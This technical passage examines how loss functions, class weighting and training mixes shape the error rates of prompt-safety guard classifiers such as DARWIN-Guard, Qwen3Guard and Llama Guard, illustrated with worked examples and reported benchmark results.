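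Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe wrote in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since become dominant again, but they are trained with the same losses, and the paper's theory depends on the loss rather than on how the model computes its logit.

### When a lower loss means fewer errors

Suppose that 70% of annotators would call a certain prompt harmful. The verdict with the fewest expected errors is to block it. The logit that minimises the expected loss is the one that minimises

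0.7 · φ(f) + 0.3 · φ(−f)

where φ is the surrogate as a function of the margin. For the logistic loss this logit is 0.85, which the sigmoid turns into exactly 0.7. For the squared loss it is 0.4, or 2 × 0.7 − 1. For the hinge loss it is 1, as it would be for any prompt that more than half of annotators call harmful. All three logits are positive, so all three losses lead to the right verdict. But the hinge loss has discarded the 70%, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who plans to move the threshold later.

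Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every probability of harm other than 0.5, forcing the logit to zero or to the wrong sign raises the expected loss. They prove that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. The condition is mild, but some reasonable-looking losses fail it. One of their examples, e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above, falls steadily but has a kink at zero. For any prompt with a probability of harm between one third and two thirds, the best logit under this loss is exactly 0. A prompt that is 40% likely to be harmful therefore gets the same verdict as one that is 60% likely to be.

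Their main theorem turns excess loss into excess error. Let R be the guard's error rate and R* the lowest error rate of any rule whatever, and let R_φ and R_φ* be the same quantities for the average surrogate loss. Then

ψ(R − R*) ≤ R_φ − R_φ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on the loss. To see where it comes from, take a prompt whose probability of harm is η and let θ = |2η − 1|. A wrong verdict on this prompt raises the expected error by θ, for example from 0.3 to 0.7 when η is 0.7. The wrong verdict also raises the expected loss. With a calibrated convex loss, the cheapest way to be wrong is to put the logit at zero, right on the boundary, and ψ(θ) is the extra loss even then. Averaging over prompts gives the theorem, because ψ is convex.

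For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, and for the squared loss it is θ². For the logistic loss divided by ln 2, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give

ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ) log₂(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)

which is about 0.72θ² when θ is small. The square matters. If a guard's average hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, its error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best possible. The same excess in the logistic loss guarantees only 12 points.

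This guarantee is weak for a guard that screens ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a guard that passes everything has an error rate of only 0.1%. Guaranteeing an error rate within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible would require an excess logistic loss below about 0.0000007.

The worst case requires many prompts on which annotators are almost evenly split, and Bartlett and colleagues prove tighter bounds when these are rare. If at least 90% of annotators agree on every prompt, θ is at least 0.8, each wrong verdict adds a lot to the loss, and the excess error is at most 1.5 times the excess logistic loss. An excess loss of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 1.5 percentage points, instead of 12.

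Smoothing a loss can weaken its guarantee on classification error. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin, 2014) studied a hinge loss with its corner rounded off by an adjustable amount. Rounding makes the loss easier to minimise and helps a classifier generalise from limited data, but more rounding weakens the link between excess loss and excess error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the square-root relation between the two excesses is universal for smooth margin losses. The cause is curvature at zero margin, so a loss can avoid this relation by being linear around that point and curving only further out. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) develops smooth losses that have the linear rate of the hinge.

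These bounds compare the guard with the best of all possible functions. The theorem is true for any guard, but it guarantees a low error rate only if R_φ − R_φ* is small, which requires a class of rules rich enough to contain the best one or come close to it. Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, split the excess loss into a part due to limited data and a part due to the network's inability to match the best function, and they bound both. The second part can be made small with a large network, but often not with a linear rule.

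### The seven prompts again

On the seven prompts, blocking those with more than 2.5 alarming words gives one error, with H = 100% and B = 75%. Suppose we instead fit a logistic regression with the logit b₀ + b₁x, where x is the number of alarming words in a prompt. At the minimum of the loss, the seven predicted probabilities must add up to the number of harmful prompts, 3, and the probabilities multiplied by x must add up to the number of alarming words in those three prompts, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. The solution is b₀ = −0.063 and b₁ = −0.047.

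| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | benign | benign | benign | harmful | harmful | harmful | benign |
| Fitted probability of harm | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

No score reaches 0.5, so the guard passes every prompt, with H = 0 and three errors. No other threshold gives fewer errors, because the slope is negative and the scores rank the prompts in the wrong order. The prompt with no alarming words has the highest score.

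The security lesson with 20 alarming words causes logistic regression to favour the worse rule. A logistic regression that blocks prompts with more than 2.5 alarming words, with a slope of 1, makes only one error but has a total loss of 19.0, of which the lesson contributes 17.5. The fitted line makes three errors, but they are all mild, so its total loss is 4.7. The fitted slope turns negative when the benign prompts contain more alarming words on average than the harmful ones, which happens once the lesson contains more than 13.

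The other losses do no better. The best line for the squared loss is −0.036 − 0.021x, which is negative for every prompt, and the hinge loss is lowest for a constant logit of −1, so both guards pass every prompt.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because no linear function of x can express the best rule. The earlier classifier that also uses x², with the logit 12.5x − x² − 25, can express it and has a total logistic loss of 0.05. Each wrong verdict adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so any classifier with a total loss below 0.69 makes no errors on its training data. Gradient descent on x and x² must eventually reach such a loss, since doubling all the weights of a classifier without errors brings its loss closer to zero.

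A guard built on a language model has thousands of features or more, so a case this crude is rare. The same problem can still occur in a small classifier with few inputs, or in any guard whose features don't separate a security lesson from an attack.

### What can be guaranteed for a restricted class

In their 2012 paper on surrogate losses, Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any convex loss and any small error rate ν, there is a data set on which some linear classifier has an error rate of ν, but the linear classifier that minimises the loss is wrong on almost all of the data.

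Their construction uses a single feature. Nearly all the harmful prompts have a small positive value M, and nearly all the benign ones have −M. A fraction ν of the prompts are outliers, half of them harmful at −1 and half benign at +1. A guard that blocks whenever the feature is positive is wrong only on the outliers. But the outliers are far from zero, so they strongly affect the fitted line, and if M is below ν/(1 − ν) they make its slope negative. With 2% outliers and M = 0.02, this happens, and the fitted guard gives the wrong verdict on 98% of prompts.

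Minimising a convex loss can guarantee a bound on the error rate if some linear classifier separates most of the data by a clear distance. Suppose the features are scaled so that every prompt lies within distance 1 of the origin, and a classifier with weights of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the prompts. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. No convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half that bound or 50%, whichever is smaller. With B = 9 and ν = 1%, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 10%, and no convex loss can guarantee one below 5%. The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss when B is large. The guarantee worsens with the square of B for the squared hinge loss, and exponentially with B for the exponential loss e^(−m).

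Dividing x by 20 puts all seven prompts within distance 1 but also shrinks the gap between x = 2 and x = 3 to 0.05. A margin of 1 on both sides of that gap requires B = 40. With one outlier in seven, the bound is 41/7, or 586%, which guarantees nothing.

In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) examine a different kind of restriction, where an outside requirement limits which sets of inputs a rule may select. For instance, a developer might insist that adding alarming words to a prompt never turns a block into a pass. They prove that if the requirement limits only these sets and leaves the scores otherwise free, minimising the hinge loss finds the best permitted rule, which no other common loss can guarantee.

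The reason lies in ψ. Suppose the ideal guard would block two kinds of prompt, but each permitted rule can block only one. Rule A passes the kind that makes up 10% of traffic and is always harmful. Rule B passes the other kind, which makes up 30% of traffic and is harmful three times out of four.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above the ideal | 10 points | 15 points |
| Extra hinge loss | 0.10 | 0.15 |
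| Extra logistic loss (÷ ln 2) | 0.10 | 0.057 |

Rule A makes fewer errors, and the hinge loss ranks it first. The logistic loss ranks Rule B first because the logistic ψ is curved and gives little weight to mistakes on uncertain prompts. Only a loss whose ψ is proportional to θ ranks rules by their errors in every case.

The result also applies to the seven prompts. If the guard can assign each x any score from −1 to 1, provided that the score never falls as x rises, the hinge loss is lowest when x = 0, 1 and 2 get −1 and all higher values get +1. This is the best threshold rule. So logistic regression went wrong because its scores had to lie on a straight line, not because more alarming words had to mean a higher score. Kitagawa and colleagues give their own example, in which the hinge loss succeeds with free scores and fails with scores on a line.

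When scores are required never to fall, even the hinge loss guarantees the lowest achievable error rate only at its exact minimum. Suppose half the prompts are of a kind that is always harmful, half are of a kind that is always benign, and the requirement prevents the harmful kind from scoring higher than the benign kind. Giving both kinds a score of 0 achieves the minimum average hinge loss, 1, with an error rate of 50%. Scoring the harmful kind −0.01 and the benign kind 0.01 raises the loss only to 1.01, but makes every verdict wrong. This matters in practice because training usually stops near a minimum rather than at it.

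More recent work replaces "the best of all functions" with "the best in the class". Zhong calls the results H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the class of rules (the hypothesis set) and not for the rejection rate. They have the form

ψ(excess error within the class + gap for the error) ≤ excess loss within the class + gap for the loss

The gap, which Zhong calls the minimizability gap, is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single rule in the class can reach and the average loss if the best rule could be chosen separately for each prompt. It is a property of the class and the data, and training can't reduce it. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that, under general assumptions, any bound of this kind for an arbitrary class must include such gaps.

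For the seven prompts, the gap is large enough to make the bound very loose. A line can take any value at a single x, so choosing a separate line for each prompt would bring the loss as close to zero as desired. The best single line has an average logistic loss, divided by ln 2, of 0.97, so the gap is also 0.97. Always answering 0.5 has a loss of 1. With this gap, the bound allows the fitted guard an error rate of up to 99%, while its actual rate is 43%. H-consistency bounds are useful for comparing losses when the gaps are small, but they can't make up for a class that fits the data badly.

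### Weighting errors is the same as moving the threshold

Developers often count errors on harmful prompts more heavily. Suppose that the loss on each harmful prompt counts a times as much, and that a certain prompt is harmful with probability η. If the guard gives it the score q, its expected weighted cross-entropy is

−aη ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = a · η/(1 − η)

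Weighting therefore multiplies the odds of harm by a, which is the same as adding ln a to the logit. The score q exceeds 0.5 when aη is greater than 1 − η, or

η > 1/(1 + a)

With a = 10, a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model is a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09, on the true probability.

| True probability of harm | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after weighting by 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

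The weighted scores rank prompts in the same order as the true probabilities, so the ROC curve doesn't change. A developer could train without weights, set the threshold to 0.09 and get the same verdicts. Subtracting ln 10, about 2.3, from the weighted logit gives the logit of the true probability.

Copying each harmful prompt ten times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 10. Collecting a training set with a larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic also gives them extra weight. Suppose that half the training prompts are harmful but only one in a thousand real ones is, and that the harmful and benign prompts in the training set are each typical of those in real traffic. Harmful prompts then have an effective weight of 999. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.1% chance that a real prompt is harmful, so a developer who reads the score as that probability overestimates it by a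 factor of 500. Only a score above 0.999 means that the prompt is more likely harmful than benign.

The equivalence is exact only if the model can represent the true probabilities. In a restricted class, weighting also changes which prompts the model fits well, so it can change the ranking, though not necessarily for the better. For the seven prompts, the sign of the slope depends only on whether harmful or benign prompts have the higher average x, and weighting the harmful class doesn't change that. With a weight of 10, the slope is still negative, but all seven scores are now above 0.5, so the guard blocks every prompt, where before it passed them all.

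### Training for a required rejection rate

A developer may have a target such as "the highest B with H at least 95%" but no particular weight in mind. Ordinary training followed by a choice of threshold is enough if the guard's ranking is as good as it can be, but it may not be enough if the guard comes from a restricted class of models. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a set of points on which the most accurate separating line is right 90% of the time. Shifting that line until recall reaches 95% lowers its precision to 50%, while a line with a different tilt has the same recall and a precision of about 65%.

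To train for such a target directly, they replace both counts with hinge losses. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the total hinge loss on benign prompts is at least the number of false blocks, and the average hinge loss on harmful prompts is at least the miss rate. The target becomes: minimise the total hinge loss on benign prompts while keeping the average on harmful prompts at or below 0.05. They turn this into a single expression with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

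(total loss on benign prompts) + λ · (average loss on harmful prompts − 0.05)

Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights to lower the expression and updating λ, which goes up if the average loss on harmful prompts is above 0.05 and down if it is below. For any fixed λ the expression is an ordinary weighted loss, so the procedure in effect searches automatically for the right class weight. It works on small batches of data and takes about as much computation as normal training.

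Eban and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to maximise precision at 95% recall. Its precision at that recall was 24.1 percentage points higher than that of the same network trained with cross-entropy, but only 0.8 points higher than that of a network trained to maximise the area under the ROC curve. Most of the gain therefore came from training for a good ranking rather than for precision at 95% recall specifically. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, optimising the area under the precision-recall curve raised that area from 82.2% to 83.3% and reduced accuracy by 0.4%. These are image classifiers, and the gains may not carry over to prompt safety classifiers.

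The hinge version of the target is stricter than the original. With 100 harmful prompts, the original permits five misses, while the hinge version limits the total hinge loss on those prompts to 5. One miss with a margin of −4 reaches that limit, and ten correctly blocked prompts with margins of 0.5 also reach it. The guard may therefore end up rejecting far more than 95% of harmful prompts and blocking many benign ones in the process.

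The method can also miss a better guard when the class is restricted. When it fits a line in x to the seven prompts, the resulting guard blocks everything except the security lesson, giving H = 100% and B = 25%. A threshold of 2.5 keeps H at 100% and raises B to 75%.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns that smooth versions of a constraint can also be too loose, leaving the original constraint unmet. In the journal version, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) propose using the smooth version only to update the model's weights, which requires a gradient. Updating the multiplier λ doesn't require one, because the update depends only on whether H is above or below 95%, which the developer can check by counting. They call this combination a proxy-Lagrangian.

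The two updates now follow different quantities and may never settle on one model, so the guarantee applies to a random mixture of models saved during training. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, prove that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. A guard with a single constraint on H would need at most two models and would pick one at random for each prompt. Its rates would be averages of the two models' rates. But someone whose prompt is blocked could send it again and might get the more lenient model.

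Another option is a surrogate that resembles the error count more closely. Goh, Cotter and Gupta, in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, use a ramp, a hinge loss with a ceiling. If the ceiling is 2, the security lesson has a loss of 2 however many alarming words it contains. On the seven prompts, a line that blocks above 2.5 with a slope of 2 then has a total loss of 2, while a constant logit of −1, which passes everything, has a loss of 6. The better rule therefore has the lower loss, which was not true of any of the convex losses. But the ramp is not convex, and it is flat once it reaches the ceiling. Prompts that the guard gets badly wrong therefore contribute no gradient, and training can stall as it does on the error count.

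## A guard model trained with cross-entropy: DARWIN-Guard

DARWIN-Guard is an eight-billion-parameter guard model. Qi and colleagues trained it with plain cross-entropy, without class weights or a constraint on either rate. Its balance between H and B therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts in its training data.

### How a language model returns a verdict

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities for the next token. Developers make a guard by putting the prompt to be judged inside a template with instructions and a list of forbidden categories, and training the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each training step raises the probability of the correct word.

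The probabilities of the two verdict words also provide a score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ignore all other tokens and compute

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two words. This equals the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe, so the difference between the two token logits is the guard's logit f.

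Training on the correct word is almost the same as minimising the logistic loss. Suppose that for a harmful prompt the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72, "safe" 0.18 and all other tokens together 0.10. The score p is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8, and the loss splits into two parts:

−ln 0.72 = −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9

The first part is the logistic loss. The second penalises the model for putting probability on words that aren't verdicts, and it shrinks to nearly zero once the model has learned the answer format.

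Many developers read off the generated word without ever computing the score. Qi and colleagues do this with DARWIN-Guard and count an unreadable answer as an error.

A developer who does use the score should not treat it as the probability that the verdict is correct. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found them overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a probability above 90%. Liu's team grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. WildGuard had the smallest average gap on prompts, 14.4 percentage points, but its gap on jailbreak prompts was 34.9 points despite an F1 of 92.8%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average gaps of 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 and 11.9 for the 9B version of ShieldGemma on a different collection of datasets.

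Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, can reduce overconfidence without changing the ROC curve. When scores bunch up near 0 and 1, a developer may need a threshold of 0.999 rather than 0.9, and such a threshold is easier to set on the logit.

### A classification head instead

Developers can also discard the vocabulary and attach a small classifier, called a classification head, to the hidden state h, the list of numbers the network has computed after reading the prompt. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses a single linear layer as the head, with one output for "safe" and one for "unsafe".

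The two designs are closer than they look. A typical language model computes each token's logit by multiplying h by a vector w that belongs to that token, so

z_unsafe − z_safe = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h

A guard that emits a verdict token is therefore also a linear classifier on the hidden state. Its weights start with values already learned for the two verdict words, whereas a new classification head usually starts with random ones. The guard can also name the category of harm after giving its verdict.

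Qwen3Guard, the family of guards from which DARWIN-Guard starts, comes in both designs. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B version that generates its verdict has an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, against 88.3 for the version with a head. At 4B the difference is only 0.2 points. The head receives the whole prompt before giving a verdict, so the report's explanation, that the head has to classify partial text, can't account for the gap on prompts. It may be true for a model's answers, which the head classifies token by token.

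A head also works on a small network that can't generate text. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks. The best of the larger guards they compared, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4. Their guard processed up to 16 times as many inputs per second. They also trained it with cross-entropy, adding a term to discourage overconfidence.

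### What DARWIN-Guard minimises

Qi and colleagues state their goal as maximising H and B, and then minimise something else. For each original prompt x they produce a reworded version x̃ with the same intent. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y = 0 for benign ones, the loss is

L = average of CE(p(x̃), y) + λ · average of CE(p(x), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy. They set λ to 1, so both versions count equally. The loss contains neither H nor B, and it contains no threshold.

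The link to the two rates runs through the training mix. Training takes 20 rounds of 500 examples each. A round has 25 harmful and 225 benign prompts, and each appears once in its original form and once reworded. Half the loss is therefore

L/2 = 0.1 · (average loss on harmful examples) + 0.9 · (average loss on benign examples)

Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never below the 0-1 loss, so on the training examples

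L / (2 ln 2) ≥ 0.1 · (1 − H) + 0.9 · (1 − B)

Reducing the loss lowers an upper bound on a weighted sum of the two error rates. In that sum, a percentage point of B counts nine times as much as a point of H, only because nine in ten examples are benign. The mix still gives H more weight than real traffic would if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, because each harmful prompt has an effective weight of 111 relative to that traffic.

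A program rewords each prompt until the current guard misjudges it, making up to 20 attempts and keeping the last version if none succeeds. A separate language model then discards versions that have changed the task or its true label. Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the guard gets wrong, while the original prompts keep it accurate on ordinary inputs. Qi and colleagues reword benign prompts as well as harmful ones so that the guard can't learn to treat strange phrasing as proof of bad intent.

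### What the training achieved

DARWIN-Guard's rejection rate averages 95.0% over the nine harmful benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the model it started from. The rate rose from 52.0% to 90.0% on S-Eval, which accounts for about two fifths of the average gain, but only from 98.2% to 99.0% on HarmBench. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Qwen3Guard, because its developers trained it to use a third label, "controversial", for prompts on which safety policies differ, while Qi and colleagues tested it with instructions that allow only "safe" and "unsafe".

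DARWIN-Guard also passes 97.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest (244 of 250), against 94.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. Its lead is larger on JBB-Benign, at 80.0% against 59.0%. Both test sets resemble the benign half of DARWIN-Guard's training data, which comes from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The results are therefore good evidence that the guard learned to handle such prompts, but weaker evidence about how it handles other kinds of unusual benign prompts.

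The 95.0% doesn't hold for every type of rewording. Qi and colleagues kept some types out of training and tested the guard on them. An early checkpoint missed 54% of these harmful prompts, and a late one missed 26%, for an H of 74%.

Rewording prompts against the current guard seems to help. When Qi and colleagues trained on the same number of examples from a fixed set of reworded prompts, average recall was 5.4 points lower, at 89.6%. They compare only recall here, so part of the difference could arise because training against the current guard makes it block more prompts overall, including benign ones.

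### Removing the benign prompts

Qi and colleagues also trained one guard without the reworded benign prompts and another without the benign branch of training. They measured pass rates on JBB-Benign and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Training | Pass rate on PIQA | Pass rate on JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No reworded benign prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
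| No benign branch | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Rejection of harmful prompts rose in both cases. Qi and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect more conservative filtering rather than better recognition of intent.

The last row is what we would expect from the loss. When every training example is harmful, no term penalises a false block, so a guard can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by answering "unsafe" to everything. Training only on harmful prompts is the same as giving them infinite weight. The guard still passes a quarter of JBB-Benign, presumably because it started as a working guard and training changed it in small steps.

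The overall balance between harmful and benign examples can't explain the result in the middle row. The original benign prompts are still there, so well over half of the examples remain benign. But removing the reworded benign prompts raises the harmful share of reworded prompts from one in ten to all of them. The mix thus sets a separate weight for each kind of prompt, and a guard with plenty of benign examples overall can still learn to block every prompt of a kind for which it has seen no benign ones.

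PIQA questions are not disguised, though, so the effect must have spread beyond disguised prompts. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues present each question with its answer choices, and a guard trained only on plain benign prompts might flag that layout. They did not test this.

The ablation also doesn't show how much of the change comes from a shift in threshold and how much from worse ranking, because each guard has only one operating point. To separate the two effects, one could lower the fully trained guard's threshold until it rejects as many harmful prompts as the others, then compare pass rates.

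Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, come closer to separating them. They trained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts, once with 7.18% harmful examples and once with 50%, and tested both guards on 133 harmful and 532 benign prompts.

| Harmful share in training | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts blocked | H | B | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% | 125 | 1 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 0.970 |
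| 50% | 128 | 5 | 96.2% | 99.1% | 0.950 |

The balanced mix raised H and lowered B, as expected. In theory it gives harmful prompts 13 times as much weight and adds about 2.6 to every logit, yet the totals changed by only seven prompts. That would make sense if most scores lie far from the threshold. The ranking also became slightly worse, but the balanced guard had only 2,336 training examples, compared with 16,267, so the mix may not be the cause.

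Qwen3Guard's developers used the same effect to label data. They had found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, starting from an even mix, made the guard pass some borderline prompts it had blocked. So they trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, had both label data that neither had seen, and marked the examples on which the two models disagreed as "controversial".

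### When harmful examples are scarce

Qi and colleagues had enough prompts of both kinds to choose their mix. Others have few harmful examples, so a classifier can reach a low average loss while learning little about them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training classifiers on such imbalanced data. The classifiers read a prompt together with a model's response and predict whether the response complied with a malicious request. Only about 3.6% of the training pairs are harmful.

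The six options were standard cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling repeats harmful pairs and undersampling drops safe ones, in both cases until 20% of the pairs are harmful. This multiplies the odds that a training pair is harmful by about 6.7, which has the same effect on an ideal classifier as a class weight of 6.7. In practice, undersampling discards about 85% of the safe pairs, and with oversampling the classifier may memorise the few harmful ones.

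Focal loss works differently. Islam and Surdeanu, who use it as part of the loss for their guard, give the formula

focal loss = (1 − p_t)^γ · CE

where p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 2, an example that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy, while one to which it gives a 10% chance of the correct label keeps 81%. The harder example has 22 times the loss of the easier one under cross-entropy, and about 1,770 times under focal loss. Thousands of easy safe examples therefore no longer drown out a few difficult harmful ones.

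The formula is the same for both classes, so focal loss doesn't inherently favour H. For a prompt with a 90% chance of being harmful, the score that minimises the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is about 0.69, and for one with a 10% chance it is about 0.31. Scores move towards 0.5 from both sides without crossing it, so at a threshold of 0.5 an ideal classifier would give the same verdicts as with cross-entropy. Developers who want to favour one class often add a class weight to the focal loss.

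For each of five classifiers, Mishra and colleagues chose the version with the highest recall on a validation set, using F1 to settle near-ties. They set the threshold to maximise F1 on the same set. The chosen versions' results on the test set are below. B is calculated here from the reported precision and recall.

| Classifier | Chosen option | H | B | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
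| Llama Guard 3 8B | weighted loss | 87.6% | 98.9% | 74.9% | 0.807 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | standard cross-entropy | 75.5% | 98.5% | 64.4% | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling | 75.1% | 98.2% | 61.3% | 0.675 |
| WildGuard 7B | oversampling | 75.9% | 97.9% | 57.6% | 0.655 |
| LAYA | focal loss | 71.5% | 98.3% | 60.3% | 0.654 |

No remedy was best for every model. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well under this imbalance, yet it was the best choice for DeBERTa. They report results only for the best option for each model, so we can't tell how much the options differed, and Llama Guard's lead may come more from the model than from the weighted loss. Choosing mainly by recall could also favour an option that flags more pairs.

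The input mattered much more than weighting or resampling could, because neither can supply information that the input lacks. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response from the fine-tuned Llama Guard, its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.885 to 0.052, close to the 0.036 expected from random scores. The test is harsh, because the classifier had learned from prompts and responses together.

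Direct comparisons of focal loss with simpler methods give it little support. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) tested it on code, where security flaws are similarly rare. Over 30 runs, one setting of focal loss had the highest accuracy, 91.9%, but did not beat class-weighted cross-entropy on F1 or the area under the ROC curve. The paper adopted the weighted loss, which reached a recall of 66.1% and needed no further tuning. The guard by Islam and Surdeanu had mixed results on ToxicChat, where few prompts are toxic. The version with 304 million parameters had an F1 of 78.6, against 74.5 for a plain classifier of the same size, but the version with 86 million scored 68.7 against 76.6. Their guard also learns to highlight the words behind each verdict, so neither difference is due to the loss alone.

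## Guard models rewarded for the correct verdict

A developer can train a guard directly on whether its verdicts are right if the guard samples them. Suppose the guard answers "unsafe" with probability p, the sigmoid of its logit f, instead of always giving the likelier verdict. The probability of a right verdict is then p for a harmful prompt and 1 − p for a benign one. Both change smoothly with f, so the objective has a nonzero slope, unlike the error count.

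The average of p over the harmful prompts is the guard's expected H, and the average of 1 − p over the benign prompts is its expected B. The expected accuracy on the training set is therefore

(harmful share of prompts) · H + (benign share of prompts) · B

No prompt can count for more than one expected error, which limits the effect of the seven prompts. When verdicts are sampled, a line with a slope of 1 that blocks above 2.5 alarming words makes 2.3 errors on average, compared with 3.4 for the line fitted by logistic regression. The logistic regression line has the lower cross-entropy, even though it makes more errors.

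If the finished guard gives the likelier verdict instead of sampling one, it makes at most twice as many errors as sampling would make on average. This is because it errs only on prompts where a sampled verdict would be wrong at least half the time.

### Learning from sampled verdicts

Reinforcement learning estimates the slope of expected accuracy by sampling verdicts. The guard draws a verdict and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the log-probability of that verdict in proportion to the reward. For a harmful prompt, the guard draws the right verdict with probability p, and log p has slope 1 − p with respect to f. Wrong verdicts contribute nothing, so the average update is p(1 − p), which is the slope of p. The reward need not be differentiable, because the estimate differentiates only the guard's probabilities.

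For the same prompt, cross-entropy has a slope of size 1 − p, which is 1/p times the slope of the expected reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same factor applies to any task with right and wrong answers.

| Probability of "unsafe" for a harmful prompt | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of expected accuracy, p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
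| Size of the cross-entropy slope, 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that eight samples include both verdicts | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 7.7% |

At p = 0.01, the guard assigns a 99% probability to "safe" for a harmful prompt. Cross-entropy gives a slope of 0.99, while expected accuracy gives a slope of only 0.0099, the same as for a prompt that the guard already gets right 99% of the time. The small slope can help if the label is wrong, because the mislabelled prompt barely affects training. But if the prompt is a successful jailbreak, the guard learns very little from a mistake that training should correct.

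Sampling makes this worse. If each sample has a 1% chance of giving the right verdict, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92% of cases, every reward is zero and the guard learns nothing from the prompt.

Most of the guards below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer is right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that a trained guard classified 85% of its training samples correctly in all four attempts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) applied GRPO to a model that sorts security alerts, and only 31 of 320 groups in one run and 23 in another produced any gradient.

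The standard version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, this raises the slope at p = 0.01 from 0.0099 to about 0.1, which is still about a tenth of the cross-entropy slope. The division can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal.

### Why cross-entropy usually comes first

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this problem. For any input, the expected gradient shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the reward does, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. Three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined contained many inputs for which this standard deviation was small. Higher learning rates, changes in sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem.

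A short supervised phase did much better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Cross-entropy training only has to raise p enough for correct answers to appear in the samples.

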